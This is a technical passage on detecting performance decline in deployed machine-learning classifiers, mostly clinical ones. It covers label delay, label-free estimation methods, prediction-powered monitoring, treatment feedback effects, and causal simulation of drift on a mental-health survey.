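One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise an alarm when any test does. This will eventually produce a false alarm, but the average time to the first one is at least 1/δ cases, where δ is each test's error rate. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) develops another method for detecting such changes, with a shorter expected delay for larger rises in loss.

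### What label delay adds

None of these tests can use a label before it exists. Roughly,

time to alarm = labels needed / labelled cases per day + label delay

At 10 flagged patients a day, the hospital collects the 178 patients it needs in 18 days. If each diagnosis takes another 30 days to confirm, the test is complete on day 48. By then the classifier has flagged 480 patients, about 38 more of them wrongly than it would have at the old precision. If staff follow up only one flagged patient in five, the result comes on day 119. A more efficient statistical test would shorten the collection period but not the 30-day wait for diagnoses.

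Solozobov gives typical delays for several fields. Customers report card fraud days or weeks after it happens. Insurance claims can take months or years to settle, and some clinical outcomes take years to appear. Banks also have to validate new software before they install it, and with both delays, confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

The labels that arrive first can also be misleading. A lender learns about a default when it happens, but has to wait the full 12 months to confirm that a borrower has not defaulted. For the first few months, every available label is therefore a default, so any model will seem to have underestimated the risk. The lender can wait until it knows the outcome for everyone who borrowed in a given month, or compare the early defaults with those of earlier groups after the same number of months.

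### Estimating performance from the classifier's own probabilities

Confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE) needs no new labels, only the classifier's recent probabilities and its decision threshold. If the classifier is well calibrated, the operator can estimate the number of correct predictions by adding up the probability that each prediction is correct.

Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 patients, with an average probability of 0.75 among those flagged and 0.05 among the rest. The expected number of true positives is 20 × 0.75 = 15, and the expected number of missed cases is 80 × 0.05 = 4. Estimated precision is 15/20, or 75%, and estimated recall is 15/19, or 79%.

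In *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025) prove that the precision and accuracy estimates are right on average if the classifier is perfectly calibrated on the current data. In simulations with calibrated probabilities, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value slightly more than 95% of the time. Two of the four researchers work for NannyML, which makes monitoring software.

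They then tried the method on eight real data sets, each with a shifted test set. For each data set, they trained a model, drew 1,000 windows of 500 cases and compared the estimated scores with the true ones. The table shows the results after the shift for four of the eight data sets. Calibration error is the typical gap between the predicted probabilities and the observed frequencies.

| Data set | Calibration error (points) | True precision (%) | Average error of estimated precision (points) |
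|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 0.1 | 77.2 | 0.4 |
| Hospital readmission | 4.1 | 65.5 | 2.8 |
| Hypertension | 14.8 | 75.3 | 11.4 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 31.9 | 51.3 | 37.5 |

For the tutoring data, estimated precision was about 89% when barely half of the positive predictions were correct. Before the shift, the average error on the same task had been 0.06 points. Across the eight data sets, the correlation between calibration error and the error in estimated precision was 0.98. However, an operator cannot use this correlation to decide when to trust the estimate, because measuring calibration on current data requires current labels.

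A good average can also hide large errors in single windows. Only 5% of the shifted unemployment cases were positive, so each window contained few positive predictions. Precision estimates for single windows were often several points off, with a two-standard-deviation range of ±12 points.

Results were worse on chest X-rays. In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for three conditions on each of three public datasets and applied them to the other two. CBPE estimated precision and F1 badly, which they attribute to poor calibration. Two standard recalibration methods did not clearly improve the estimates.

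Their own method uses labelled validation data to find a confidence cut-off, rather than assuming that the probabilities are accurate. The cut-off is set so that the share of positive predictions above it equals the true precision. On new data, the share of positive predictions above the same cut-off is the estimated precision. A second cut-off does the same for negative predictions. This method worked best overall on the other collections, but no method worked well when the researchers changed how common the disease was, which may be the most ordinary shift a hospital meets. They varied the share of positive images from 5% to 95%, and the estimates became less accurate as the share moved away from the original 38%.

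Covariate shift can also damage calibration. Kivimäki (2025) presents a variant called PAPE, which adapts the calibration to the new inputs. However, *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) reports that, under simulated covariate shifts, simply averaging the confidence scores often estimated accuracy better than more complex methods did, though the ranking depended heavily on the case.

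All of these methods fail under concept shift if the inputs stay the same. In the earlier two-value example, a calibrated classifier gives a probability of 0.8 when X = 1 and 0.2 when X = 0, so its estimated accuracy is 80%. This estimate is still correct after the covariate shift. After the concept shift, the classifier gives the same probabilities, so the estimate stays at 80%, but true accuracy falls to 60%.

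*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) states that the method assumes no concept drift and reports lower accuracy in preliminary tests on data with such drift. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proves the CBPE identity separately for each predicted class and likewise treats calibration as an assumption that drift can break between recalibrations.

### Disagreement between equally good models

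Several models can fit the same training data about equally well and still give different answers for unusual cases. If they start to disagree more often after deployment, the training data may not determine the answers for the new cases. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor called D3M based on this idea.

D3M needs a neural network with a special last layer, a set of held-out cases from the training period, and batches of new, unlabelled cases. It works in three stages.

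1. **Train.** The last layer learns a probability distribution over the network's output scores, where an ordinary layer would give one fixed set. The average over this distribution gives the classifier's normal predictions, and random draws from it act as alternative models.
2. **Calibrate.** The operator draws a batch of held-out cases, generates many alternative sets of predictions, and records the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the normal predictions. Repeating this for many batches shows how much disagreement is normal.
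3. **Deploy.** The operator calculates the same maximum for a batch of new cases and raises an alarm if it is above, say, the 90th percentile of the recorded values.

With that percentile, about 10% of batches will cause a false alarm if the data have not changed. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with enough cases and under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the method detects harmful shifts and rarely raises an alarm for harmless ones. The proof does not fully cover the practical version, because the idealised one searches all models that fit the training data well, while the practical one draws models at random, and some of these may not fit well.

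The main experiment used three data sets on which a shift was known to harm the classifier. The table shows how often four methods detected the shift from only 50 unlabelled cases, with a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

| Method | Heart disease at other hospitals | CIFAR-10.1 photographs | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Detectron, an earlier disagreement method | 82% | 83% | 96% |
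| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 69% |
| Classifier trained to tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |

Detectron did better on two of the three, but it needs the original training data and has to train new models during monitoring. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for that purpose. D3M was also erratic on the heart-disease data. Its detection rate was 38% with 10 cases and 25% with 20, and the 69% has a standard deviation of 33 points across ten runs. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M needs careful tuning.

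They also used hospital records to predict death within 14 days. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later half-years, and D3M raised few alarms, while the other methods raised more. This is the stronger of the two hospital results, because it is hard to build a drift monitor that ignores harmless change. In the other test, they trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test data. Accuracy fell clearly, and every method detected the drop, including D3M.

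The proof that disagreement reveals harm assumes that there is no concept shift, meaning that the correct answer for any given input has not changed. Like any second classifier, the alternative models cannot detect concept shift if the inputs stay the same.

### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

Operators can often get true labels for a small share of current cases, for example by paying a specialist to review them. Prediction-powered risk monitoring (PPRM) combines these with labels that another model generates for the remaining cases. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as an extension of the sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

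In its simplest form, the risk estimate at each step is

estimated risk = A + (B − C)

The estimated error rate is A + (B − C), where A is the classifier's error rate on the unlabelled cases, scored against the model-made labels. B is its error rate on the labelled cases, scored against the true labels, and C is the same but scored against model-made labels. Suppose the classifier disagrees with the labelling model on 12% of 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 cases reviewed by a specialist, it is wrong 20% of the time but disagrees with the labelling model only 14% of the time. The model-made labels therefore understate the error rate on the reviewed cases by six percentage points, so the estimate is 12% + 6% = 18%.

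The correction makes the estimate right on average, however poor the labelling model is. A good labelling model also makes the estimate less variable than one from the 100 true labels alone. Zhang and colleagues multiply A and C by a weight set from earlier data, so that a poor labelling model has less influence. They then apply the same alarm rule as before, with a lower bound that is valid at all times. The limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm still holds, with no assumption about the labelling model or the type of shift.

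In their image experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to photographs and provided one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. The classifier's risk became intolerable at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the same test using only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method with no new labels raised no alarm in the period. PPRM cut the delay from about 200 steps to about 160, a useful but modest gain given that it used 15 unlabelled cases for every labelled one. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a hospital, and a stricter limit would delay both alarms.

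A second experiment monitored a small language model that answered multiple-choice and similar questions, with larger models supplying the extra labels. The risk became intolerable at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with PPRM and about step 530 with true labels alone. The average time to alarm was 509 steps with the weakest of five labelling models and 450 with the strongest.

Unlike CBPE and D3M, PPRM can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. In the two-value example, suppose the labelling model uses the same outdated rule as the classifier. They always agree, so A and C are both zero. The error rate measured with the true labels is 40%, so the estimate is also 40%.

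This works only if the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same current population, and label delay breaks that condition. If the specialist's labels are for cases from before the concept shift, B is 20% and so is the estimate. The operator can pair old labels with unlabelled cases from the same date, but the estimate will then be as old as the labels. The condition also fails if doctors send only difficult cases to the specialist, because B − C is then the correction for difficult cases and may be wrong for the rest.

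### What an average score can hide

Even a precise and timely overall score can hide a serious decline in one group. Suppose a classifier's precision is 0.78 in both the majority and minority groups, and one in five flagged patients belongs to the minority. If precision falls to 0.50 in the minority and rises to 0.85 in the majority, overall precision is still 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78. Dolin and colleagues warn that average scores can mask such declines.

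Monitoring each group separately takes many more labels. To detect a fall from 0.78 to 0.70 in one group, the hospital still needs about 178 labelled positive predictions from that group. If the group makes up 5% of flagged patients and the classifier flags 10 patients a day, collecting them takes almost a year, plus any delay in getting the labels. Testing many groups also requires correcting for repeated testing. Finding which groups are affected after an alarm is a separate problem.

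Two changes can also cancel each other's effect on precision across the whole population. The classifier in the earlier example flags 80% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and its precision is two thirds when 20% of patients are ill. During an epidemic, the share of ill patients rises to 30%, which would raise precision on its own. In the same month, a faulty instrument increases the share of healthy patients flagged from 10% to 17%. Precision stays at about two thirds, so the hospital doesn't notice the fault. When the epidemic ends, months after the instrument failed, precision drops to about 54%.

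F1 can hide errors in the same way because it combines precision and recall. On the hypertension data, the CBPE estimate of F1 was off by less than 0.1 points, even though the precision estimate was off by 11.4 points and the recall estimate by 6.4 in the opposite direction. Tracking precision and recall separately, along with the share of cases flagged, is therefore safer.

### An alarm does not give the cause

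A performance alarm shows that the hospital's classifier's performance has dropped, but not why. Suppose 20% of patients are ill and the classifier flags 80% of them, along with 5.6% of healthy patients, giving a precision of 0.78. If the share of ill patients drops to 14%, precision falls to 0.70. If that share stays at 20% but a badly calibrated instrument causes the classifier to flag 8.6% of healthy patients, precision also falls to 0.70.

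A CUSUM chart of the flagged patients' outcomes would climb at the same average rate in both cases. In the first, the classifier detects illness as well as before, and the hospital may only need to adjust its probabilities or threshold. In the second, the hospital needs to repair the instrument, and retraining the classifier on the faulty readings could cause new mistakes after the repair. The chart could also climb because doctors treated the flagged patients early enough to prevent the outcome, so that correct warnings now count as false positives.

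## When acting on predictions changes the outcomes

Suppose a hospital's classifier flags 100 patients who each have a 60% risk of deteriorating without treatment. If none were treated, 60 would deteriorate and the classifier's precision would be 0.60. Clinicians treat all 100, which prevents 30 of the 60 events. The other 30 patients still deteriorate, and the hospital records the remaining 70 as false alarms. Observed precision is therefore 0.30, even though every risk estimate was correct.

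On a performance monitor, effective treatment would look like model failure. If a new treatment prevented half of the events in the earlier CUSUM example, measured precision would fall from 0.78 to 0.39, and the chart would raise an alarm after about 27 flagged patients, or in less than three days.

Machine-learning papers call this kind of feedback "performativity", and medical papers often call it "confounding medical interventions". *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of TREWS, a sepsis warning system that reduced deaths in hospital by making high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics.

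Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. If doctors give less treatment to patients with poor predicted survival, more of those patients die, which seems to confirm the predictions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines cases like this, where patients are worse off but the model still ranks them well. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. In the example above, the 60% estimates could have stayed calibrated only if acting on them had not changed outcomes.

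### Performance if nobody had acted

The main path in the causal graph is

inputs → prediction → treatment → outcome

The inputs also have arrows to treatment and outcome, because clinicians examine the patient themselves and sicker patients are more likely to deteriorate. Deployment adds the arrow from prediction to treatment. This leaves the mechanism for the outcome, P(outcome | inputs, treatment), unchanged, but it changes P(outcome | inputs), which does not condition on treatment, so the classifier causes a concept shift in its own data.

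To judge the classifier, the hospital needs Y⁰, the outcome each patient would have had if nobody had acted on the prediction. The precision it wants is

P(Y⁰ = 1 | flagged)

This is 0.60 in the example, while the observed precision, P(Y = 1 | flagged), is 0.30. When a treated patient stays well, nobody can tell whether the treatment worked or the patient was never going to deteriorate. The hospital therefore needs either some untreated patients or an estimate of the treatment's effect.

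### Hiding some predictions at random

The most direct remedy is to calculate every prediction but hide a random subset from clinicians. Patients whose predictions are hidden get the care they would have had without the classifier, and the random choice makes them comparable with the other patients.

If the hospital hides 10 of the 100 flags, about three more patients will deteriorate. A hospital that flags 10 patients a day and hides one flag in ten also needs about six months, instead of 18 days, to collect the 178 outcomes used in the earlier precision test. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) write in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that once clinicians rely on a tool, hiding its output may put patients at risk or unfairly deprive them of care.

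That objection is weaker when the outcome is mild. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Post-Market Monitoring Framework for Machine Learning-based Medical Devices*, consider a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. They suggest that hospitals might agree to randomise the anti-nausea drugs themselves, because the complication is not life-threatening.

A hospital could instead track whether its patients do better overall, but this is a poor substitute for measuring the classifier. Ansari and colleagues point out that outcomes may fail to improve because clinicians ignore the alerts or have no effective treatment, and may improve because of the season.

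Researchers have also developed tests for whether feedback is present. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) describes one that intervenes on a limited number of cases and gives a yes-or-no answer. Operators can repeat the test, since the feedback may change over time. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which aims to distinguish drift caused by the model from drift with other causes.

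### Giving more weight to untreated patients

If the hospital can't hide predictions, it might score the classifier only on flagged patients whom clinicians didn't treat. But these patients are rarely typical of all flagged patients. Suppose 60 of the 100 flagged patients have a risk of 80% and the other 40 have a risk of 30%, so the average risk is 60%. Clinicians treat three quarters of the first group and one quarter of the second.

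| | Higher risk | Lower risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Untreated | 15 | 30 | 45 |
| Events among the untreated | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Chance of being untreated | 0.25 | 0.75 | |
| Events after weighting | 48 | 12 | 60 |

Precision among the untreated is 21/45, or 47%. Inverse propensity weighting divides each untreated patient's contribution by that patient's chance of being untreated. The 15 higher-risk patients then represent 60 and the 30 lower-risk patients represent 40, which gives the correct precision of 60%.

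The method assumes conditional exchangeability and positivity. Conditional exchangeability means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treated and untreated would have had the same risk without treatment. This fails if clinicians notice warning signs that the records omit. Positivity means that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated, which is less likely when a classifier is good and clinicians trust it. If clinicians treated 98% of the higher-risk group, about one of those 60 patients would go untreated. That patient would have a weight of 50, and the estimate would depend almost entirely on their outcome.

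The hospital must also estimate the chances of treatment, usually in a preliminary period after deployment. These chances can change as clinicians gain or lose trust in the classifier.

Adding treatment to the classifier's inputs may not solve the problem. Ansari and colleagues warn that ordinary predictive models often associate treatment with higher risk, because sicker patients receive it. The model's risk estimates would then rise for treated patients while their observed event rate fell.

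### Monitoring calibration among the untreated

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues avoid weights by monitoring a different criterion. At each level of predicted risk, they compare the prediction with observed outcomes among untreated patients. If treatment depends only on the prediction and chance, untreated patients with an estimate of 60% represent all patients with that estimate. Treating most of these patients leaves fewer cases to study but does not bias the comparison. If treatment also depends on other recorded variables, the analyst can include those too.

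The method can also work when clinicians use unrecorded information, provided that the resulting bias stays constant. For example, suppose patients with an estimated risk of 60% have a true risk of 60% overall, but clinicians treat the sicker ones, so the untreated patients have a true risk of 50%. If the true risk later falls to 50% for all patients with that estimate and to 40% for the untreated, the monitor still underestimates the risk by 10 percentage points but measures the 10-point drop correctly.

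The researchers tested the method in simulations with three levels of clinician trust. The risks changed most for patients with the highest predictions, whom trusting clinicians were also most likely to treat, so more trust generally meant slower detection. In the high-trust simulation, a monitor based on inverse weights had no power to detect the change, even with the true treatment probabilities. The researchers' own monitor did better there, and a Bayesian alternative performed about as well as theirs.

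They then applied it to the records of 2,434 surgical patients at the University of California, San Francisco. They trained a model on records from January 2018 to May 2019 to predict nausea and vomiting, and started monitoring in mid-December 2019 with a 20% chance of a false alarm. Both their monitor and the Bayesian one raised an alarm in late 2020. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The monitor could not identify which of these changes was responsible. The change in drug policy is a particular problem for the method because it may have altered which patients went untreated, which would violate the method's assumption.

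When the researchers retrained the model continually and monitored it from October 2020, neither monitor raised an alarm. The AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59, which is not much better than guessing. The researchers used past records, so the model had not influenced anyone's care. The case therefore shows how the monitor behaves when clinicians treat patients selectively, but not how it responds to feedback from a deployed model.

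### Six ways to monitor a readmission model

Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare several criteria directly. Their example is a model that predicts whether a patient will make an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians can schedule a follow-up appointment five days after discharge or leave the patient without one, and the model estimates the risk under each option. The researchers considered three requirements:

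1. Average precision and negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not return) stay above set thresholds.
2. Both measures stay above their thresholds in each chosen subgroup.
3. The model is not overconfident for any kind of patient. An estimate above 50% must not exceed the true risk by more than a set tolerance, and an estimate below 50% must not fall short of it by more than that.

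They tested each requirement once with records of clinicians' own decisions and once with records from randomised follow-up, which makes six monitors. A seventh, naive monitor used observed precision and negative predictive value without correction.

In the simulations, the true risks changed abruptly after 500 patients. The researchers varied the size of the change (10 or 20 percentage points), which patients it affected, and whether it applied to those with or without an appointment, which gave 12 settings. They set the alarm limits to give a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients.

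Among the corrected monitors, those that checked for overconfidence consistently had the most power. The naive monitor was the fastest when the change affected everyone, because observed precision had already dropped at deployment, but it was among the slowest in other settings. Its speed in the first case was partly luck, since the feedback happened to push precision in the same direction as the real decline.

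Randomisation sped up detection when risks changed for patients with an appointment. It slowed detection when risks changed for patients without one, because the randomised scheme left fewer patients without an appointment than clinicians did. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that checking for overconfidence in ordinary records is a reasonable choice for this model.

The simulations favour that choice in two ways. First, the simulated change moved true risks towards 50%, which makes a model overconfident, and that is the fault the third requirement is meant to catch. Second, the simulated clinicians based their decisions only on the model's estimates and chance, so no private information could bias the results. The ranking might differ in a hospital where the model becomes underconfident or where clinicians know more than the records contain.

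### Correcting the scores for the effect of treatment

These monitors test whether performance has changed, but a hospital may also want to know what its precision is now. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from the effect of the treatment. Their formula is

corrected precision = observed precision − CE / P(flagged)

CE is the causal effect of the classifier on the overall event rate, and it is negative if the classifier prevents events. The hospital calculates it as

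CE = (effect of treatment × share treated now) − (effect of treatment × share treated before deployment)

Each effect is an average over the patients treated in that period.

Suppose the 100 flagged patients come from a group of 1,000, and 45 of the 900 unflagged patients also deteriorate. Nobody received the treatment before deployment. Now 10% receive it, and it lowers their risk by an average of 30 percentage points, so CE is −0.03. Corrected precision is 0.30 + 0.03/0.10 = 0.60. A similar correction raises recall from the observed 40% to the true 57%. Negative predictive value needs no correction if the classifier influences care only through its flags.

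To show the size of the problem, the researchers took a published model for hospital patients and changed the outcome labels to simulate additional treatment. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the observed AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, which is worse than guessing, although the predictions did not change. This can happen because successful treatment prevents events among high-risk patients, so the events that remain are mainly those the model missed.

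The simulation used to test the correction had a million patients and 100 clinicians, with 100 runs in which the clinicians gave increasing weight to alerts. In the simplest of four scenarios, the treatment was new. In the most complex, hospitals also introduced another tool, such as a new biomarker, that promoted the same treatment. When the chance of treatment had risen by 16 percentage points, observed recall was off by about 40% of its true value and observed precision by about 65%. The corrected estimates stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios.

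The simulation was an easier test than a real hospital would be, because the simulated clinicians used no information that only they could see and the model's true performance never declined. It therefore shows that the correction can remove an artificial decline, but it doesn't test whether the correction can detect a real one.

The hospital could underestimate a real decline if it assumes that treatment always lowers risk by the same number of percentage points. In the example, suppose the true risk of flagged patients falls to 40% and treatment still prevents half of the events. Observed precision is then 20%. If the hospital still assumes that treatment lowers risk by 30 points, it will estimate precision at 50% and miss half of the decline. It has to update its estimate of the treatment's effect for the patients it now treats.

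Errors in the estimated effect matter most when the classifier leads to many more treatments. If the hospital overestimates the effect by 10 points, its corrected precision in the original example will be 70% instead of 60%. Ansari and colleagues show that a constant error largely cancels out if the classifier changes which patients are treated but not how many, as in an intensive care unit that is always full.

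### Retraining on altered outcomes

Feedback also damages the data used to train future models. If the hospital retrains its classifier on the new records without accounting for treatment, the classifier will predict a 30% risk for patients like the original 100. If the hospital treats only patients with a predicted risk above 50%, it would then stop treating this group, and 60 of the next 100 would deteriorate.

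Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated such effects in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, using the records of 130,000 patients from two hospital systems. In their first scenario, a model predicted death after admission to intensive care. They divided the data into ten periods, trained the model on one period and used it in the next. To represent successful treatment, they changed the recorded outcome from death to survival for a share of the correctly flagged patients. Then they retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

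When only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74. With recall held at 90%, specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly left unflagged, fell from 44% to 27%. Averaged over all rounds, specificity fell from 60% to 48% when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, and to 41% when 50% did.

Ten times as many successful warnings caused surprisingly little additional damage. One possible reason is that the researchers also changed 1% of correctly unflagged survivors to deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because the model rated them as safe. Survivors greatly outnumber deaths, so this change may account for much of the damage at the 5% level.

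The second scenario shows how one model can degrade the data for another. A model first predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the correct kidney warnings worked, 185 of these 404 patients survived instead. The new model's AUROC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%. Its developers might not know that the kidney model had affected their data.

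In a third scenario, the hospital used both models at once. Acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition, so the researchers counted any other prediction for that patient as out of date. When clinicians acted on 75% of correct warnings, 5,841 of the 23,053 kidney predictions and 6,962 of the death predictions were counted as out of date. These counts are probably too high, because many treatments would barely change a patient's other risks.

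Vaid and colleagues tried removing treated patients from the training data and adding an input that recorded whether clinicians had acted on a prediction. Neither method fully restored performance. Both require the hospital to know which predictions clinicians acted on, and a Mount Sinai statement about the research recommends that health systems promptly start tracking this.

### Different causes, the same error record

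In the original example, the hospital's error record shows 30 events among 100 flagged patients. A simulation based on the causal graph can vary the patients' true risk, the clinicians' response and the effect of treatment separately, and it shows that very different situations can produce this record.

| True risk of flagged patients | Share treated | Events prevented among the treated | Observed precision |
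|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 30% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 30% | 100% | 0% | 30% |

In the first row, the classifier works as well as it did before deployment. In the second, it has become worse, and clinicians have lost trust in it and treat only half of the patients it flags. If the hospital moved from the first situation to the second, the two changes would cancel out and observed precision would stay at 30%. In the third row, the classifier is worse and the treatment has no effect.

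The simulation also shows which records would be inconsistent with a working classifier. If the true risk is still 60% and treatment prevents at most half the events, observed precision should not fall below 30%, except by chance. A sustained precision of 20% would mean the classifier has become worse or the treatment works better than the hospital thought.

A simulation cannot show which row describes the hospital's situation, but it can help plan a test that would. Among patients with hidden flags, precision would be 60% in the first situation, 40% in the second and 30% in the third. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, distinguishing 60% from 40% requires about 38 such patients. At one hidden flag a day, the hospital would reach that number in less than six weeks, and would then have to wait for the last labels to arrive.

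## Simulating a chosen change in one causal mechanism

The simulation of flagged patients above used a simple causal graph and a few assumed percentages. To stress-test a real classifier, an analyst needs a causal model fitted to real records. Lafrance and colleagues build one from a table of survey answers, weaken one of its causal links in small steps, and score the unchanged classifier on the data the causal model generates at each step. They call the causal model a "digital twin", an engineering term for a simulation of a particular real system, though they describe theirs as a useful proxy rather than a perfect replica.

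### Learning the graph

They find the arrows with the PC algorithm, which starts with a line between every pair of variables. It removes a line if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases that have the same values for some of the other variables. Suppose rain causes accidents only by making roads wet. Rain and accidents are then correlated, but not among days with equally wet roads, so the algorithm removes the line between them.

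The directions of the arrows are harder to find. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, list several graphs that fit this pattern equally well, including X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z. The graph X → Y ← Z does not fit, because it makes X and Z independent overall. The data can therefore determine the directions of some arrows but not others. Experts help by ruling out impossible arrows, such as one from an employer's policies to an employee's age.

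The algorithm assumes that the graph has no loops, that every independence in the data reflects a missing arrow, and that no unmeasured factor influences two of the recorded variables.

### Fitting an equation to each variable

Each variable with causes then gets a regression equation. For a numeric variable, this is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise. For a yes-or-no variable, the simulator calculates

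score = b + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + u

where the x values are the variable's direct causes, b and the β values come from a logistic regression, and u is Gaussian noise. The answer is yes if the score is above zero. A variable with several categories gets one score per category, and the highest score wins. For variables without causes, such as age, the simulator draws values from a distribution fitted to the data.

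A regression represents the effect of one variable on another as a single number, which the analyst can read and change. A neural network might fit the data more closely, but it would have no such number.

### Weakening a link

To simulate drift, the analyst multiplies a chosen coefficient:

β′ = (1 + δ) · β

With δ = −0.35 the link is 35% weaker, and with δ = 0.5 it is half as strong again. Let D(δ) be the data generated after the change, C the classifier and M a performance measure such as precision. The robustness curve is M(C, D(δ)) plotted against δ. Given a safety threshold τ, the breaking point is the tested value of δ closest to zero for which

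M(C, D(δ)) < τ

Suppose half of a company's employees say that their mental health interferes with their work. Of these, 78% have sought treatment, compared with 22% of the others. A simple classifier predicts treatment for everyone who reports interference, so its precision is 78%. The log-odds of treatment are 1.27 in one group and −1.27 in the other. Multiplying both by (1 + δ) gives the robustness curve:

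precision(δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.27(1 + δ)))

Precision is 73% at δ = −0.2 and 65% at δ = −0.5. With a threshold of 70%, the breaking point is about −0.33.

### A survey of technology workers

Lafrance and colleagues applied the method to a survey by Open Sourcing Mental Illness (OSMI) on mental health in technology work. Its 23 variables cover demographics, employers' policies and attitudes to mental health. Their main classifier uses the other 22 variables to predict whether a respondent has sought treatment. They built it with XGBoost, a program for decision-tree models, and its F1 was about 0.80. When learning the graph, they required that age, gender, self-employment and family history have no causes and that treatment have no effects.

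In the "Self Help" scenario, employees' mental health still interferes with their work, but more of them see professional treatment as inaccessible or useless and try to cope alone. In the causal model, this weakens the effect of work interference on treatment. A classifier that relies on the original relationship should then predict treatment for people who have not sought it.

The researchers set the safety threshold at a precision of 0.70. This is 40% higher than the 0.50 that random predictions would achieve, since about half of the respondents had sought treatment.

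They weakened the link in 20 steps to δ = −0.5, generating 200 people at each step, and tracked precision over a rolling window of 300 people. Precision stayed above 0.70 up to δ = −0.30 and fell consistently below that level at about −0.35. A random forest, another type of tree model, had a similar breaking point. The change did not affect the inputs, and input monitors run on the same scenario raised no reliable alarm.

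Repeating the simulation 50 times gave a mean breaking point of −0.327, with a 95% interval from −0.444 to −0.206. Lafrance and colleagues therefore treat the breaking point as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They advise operators to watch for changes in what the interference question means to respondents and to reconsider using it as a stand-in for treatment.

### How precise is the breaking point?

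A more detailed set of results, with 500 simulated people per step, shows how noisy the estimate is. These are some of the 21 rows:

| δ | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.783 | 0.833 |
| −0.10 | 0.801 | 0.838 |
| −0.15 | 0.683 | 0.836 |
| −0.225 | 0.747 | 0.800 |
| −0.30 | 0.644 | 0.789 |
| −0.35 | 0.717 | 0.789 |
| −0.40 | 0.662 | 0.783 |
| −0.50 | 0.688 | 0.733 |

By the formal definition, the breaking point in these results is −0.15, less than half the reported value. At −0.35, precision is back above the threshold. Weakening the link by 35% should not leave the classifier more precise than weakening it by 15%, and chance is enough to explain the difference. The classifier flags about 280 of the 500 people at each step, so the standard error of precision is about 2.7 percentage points, and the two precision values are only 3.4 points apart.

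The estimate also depends on how the analyst deals with this noise:

| Rule | Breaking point |
|---|---|
| First step with precision below 0.70 | −0.15 |
| First of three consecutive steps below 0.70 | −0.275 |
| Where a straight line fitted to all 21 values crosses 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Mean of 50 runs, using three consecutive steps | −0.327 |
| Rolling window of 300 people | −0.35 |

Apart from the formal definition, the rules agree reasonably well, so precision probably crosses 0.70 when the link is about 30% weaker. Most of the noise could have been avoided by simulating more people, which takes almost no compute. With 100,000 people per step, the standard error would be about 0.2 points.

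Simulating more people would also shrink the 95% interval, because the interval reflects only the randomness of the simulation. Lafrance and colleagues call their 50 repetitions a bootstrap, but a bootstrap usually resamples the original data, which here would mean drawing a new set of respondents and refitting the equations each time. They changed only the simulation's random seed, so the interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from having surveyed a limited number of people.

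The threshold matters more than they suggest. They state that small changes to it would not affect their qualitative conclusions, but their detailed results show otherwise. Under the rule of three consecutive steps, a threshold of 0.75 gives a breaking point of −0.125. With a threshold of 0.65 there is no breaking point, so the classifier would count as robust.

In the detailed results, recall falls by 10 points, about as much as precision. This also differs from the description of the main curve, in which recall is stable while precision drops. A possible reason, based on the two-group example, is that shrinking the coefficient makes treatment less likely for people who report interference but more likely for those who don't. At δ = −0.33, precision and recall are both 70%, and half of all employees have still sought treatment.

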